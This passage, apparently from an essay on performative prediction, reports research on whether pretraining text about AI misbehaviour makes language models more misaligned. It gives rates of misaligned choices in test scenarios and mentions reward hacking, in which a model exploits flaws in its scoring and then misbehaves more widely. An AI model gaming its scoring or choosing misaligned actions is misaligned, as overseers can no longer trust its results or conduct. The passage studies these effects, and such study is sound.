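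Developers often just retrain a predictive model on new data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this leads to a stable forecast if small changes in the forecast have small enough effects and the measure of error is well behaved. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the conclusion to any forecaster that, in the long run, does about as well on the data it sees as the best fixed forecast. But a stable forecast can be a bad one. In an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), methods for finding stable forecasts converge to the forecast with the largest error.

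### Training text that describes AI misbehaviour

Language models learn from text that includes many predictions about AI, in both fiction and safety research. If training on text about deceptive AI systems makes a model more deceptive, those predictions are partly self-fulfilling. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. Some models got ordinary web text, and others got web text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more got ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations in one case and well in the other.

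Each model then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. Some questions came from articles and covered scenarios similar to those in the synthetic documents. Others came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
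| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that descriptions of good behaviour help is much stronger than the evidence that extra descriptions of bad behaviour do harm. Adding descriptions of bad behaviour made a difference of only six points, and none on the textbook questions. After further training to follow instructions and behave safely, the model that had read them made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. The benefit of good examples lasted better. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

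The models were fairly small and made written choices in imagined scenarios, and the documents described AI systems in general, not the model reading them. The documents may have worked by teaching the model what an AI assistant is like, without the model treating them as forecasts of its own conduct. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes related work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. In that work, reward hacking led to wider misbehaviour, which disappeared when training documents broke the association between reward hacking and being bad. Standard safety training improved the model's conduct in chats but not when it carried out tasks as an agent.

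Text that shapes a model's initial inclinations could have a lasting effect in a stag hunt, because a learner that treats the forecast as given tends to keep the option it starts with. Suppose, for illustration, that the rates on the article questions were starting probabilities of full cooperation in the access game. The model trained on ordinary text would start at 55%, below the threshold of 3/4, and learn to divert effort. The model trained on good examples would start at 91% and learn to cooperate, provided its designers kept exploration below a quarter.
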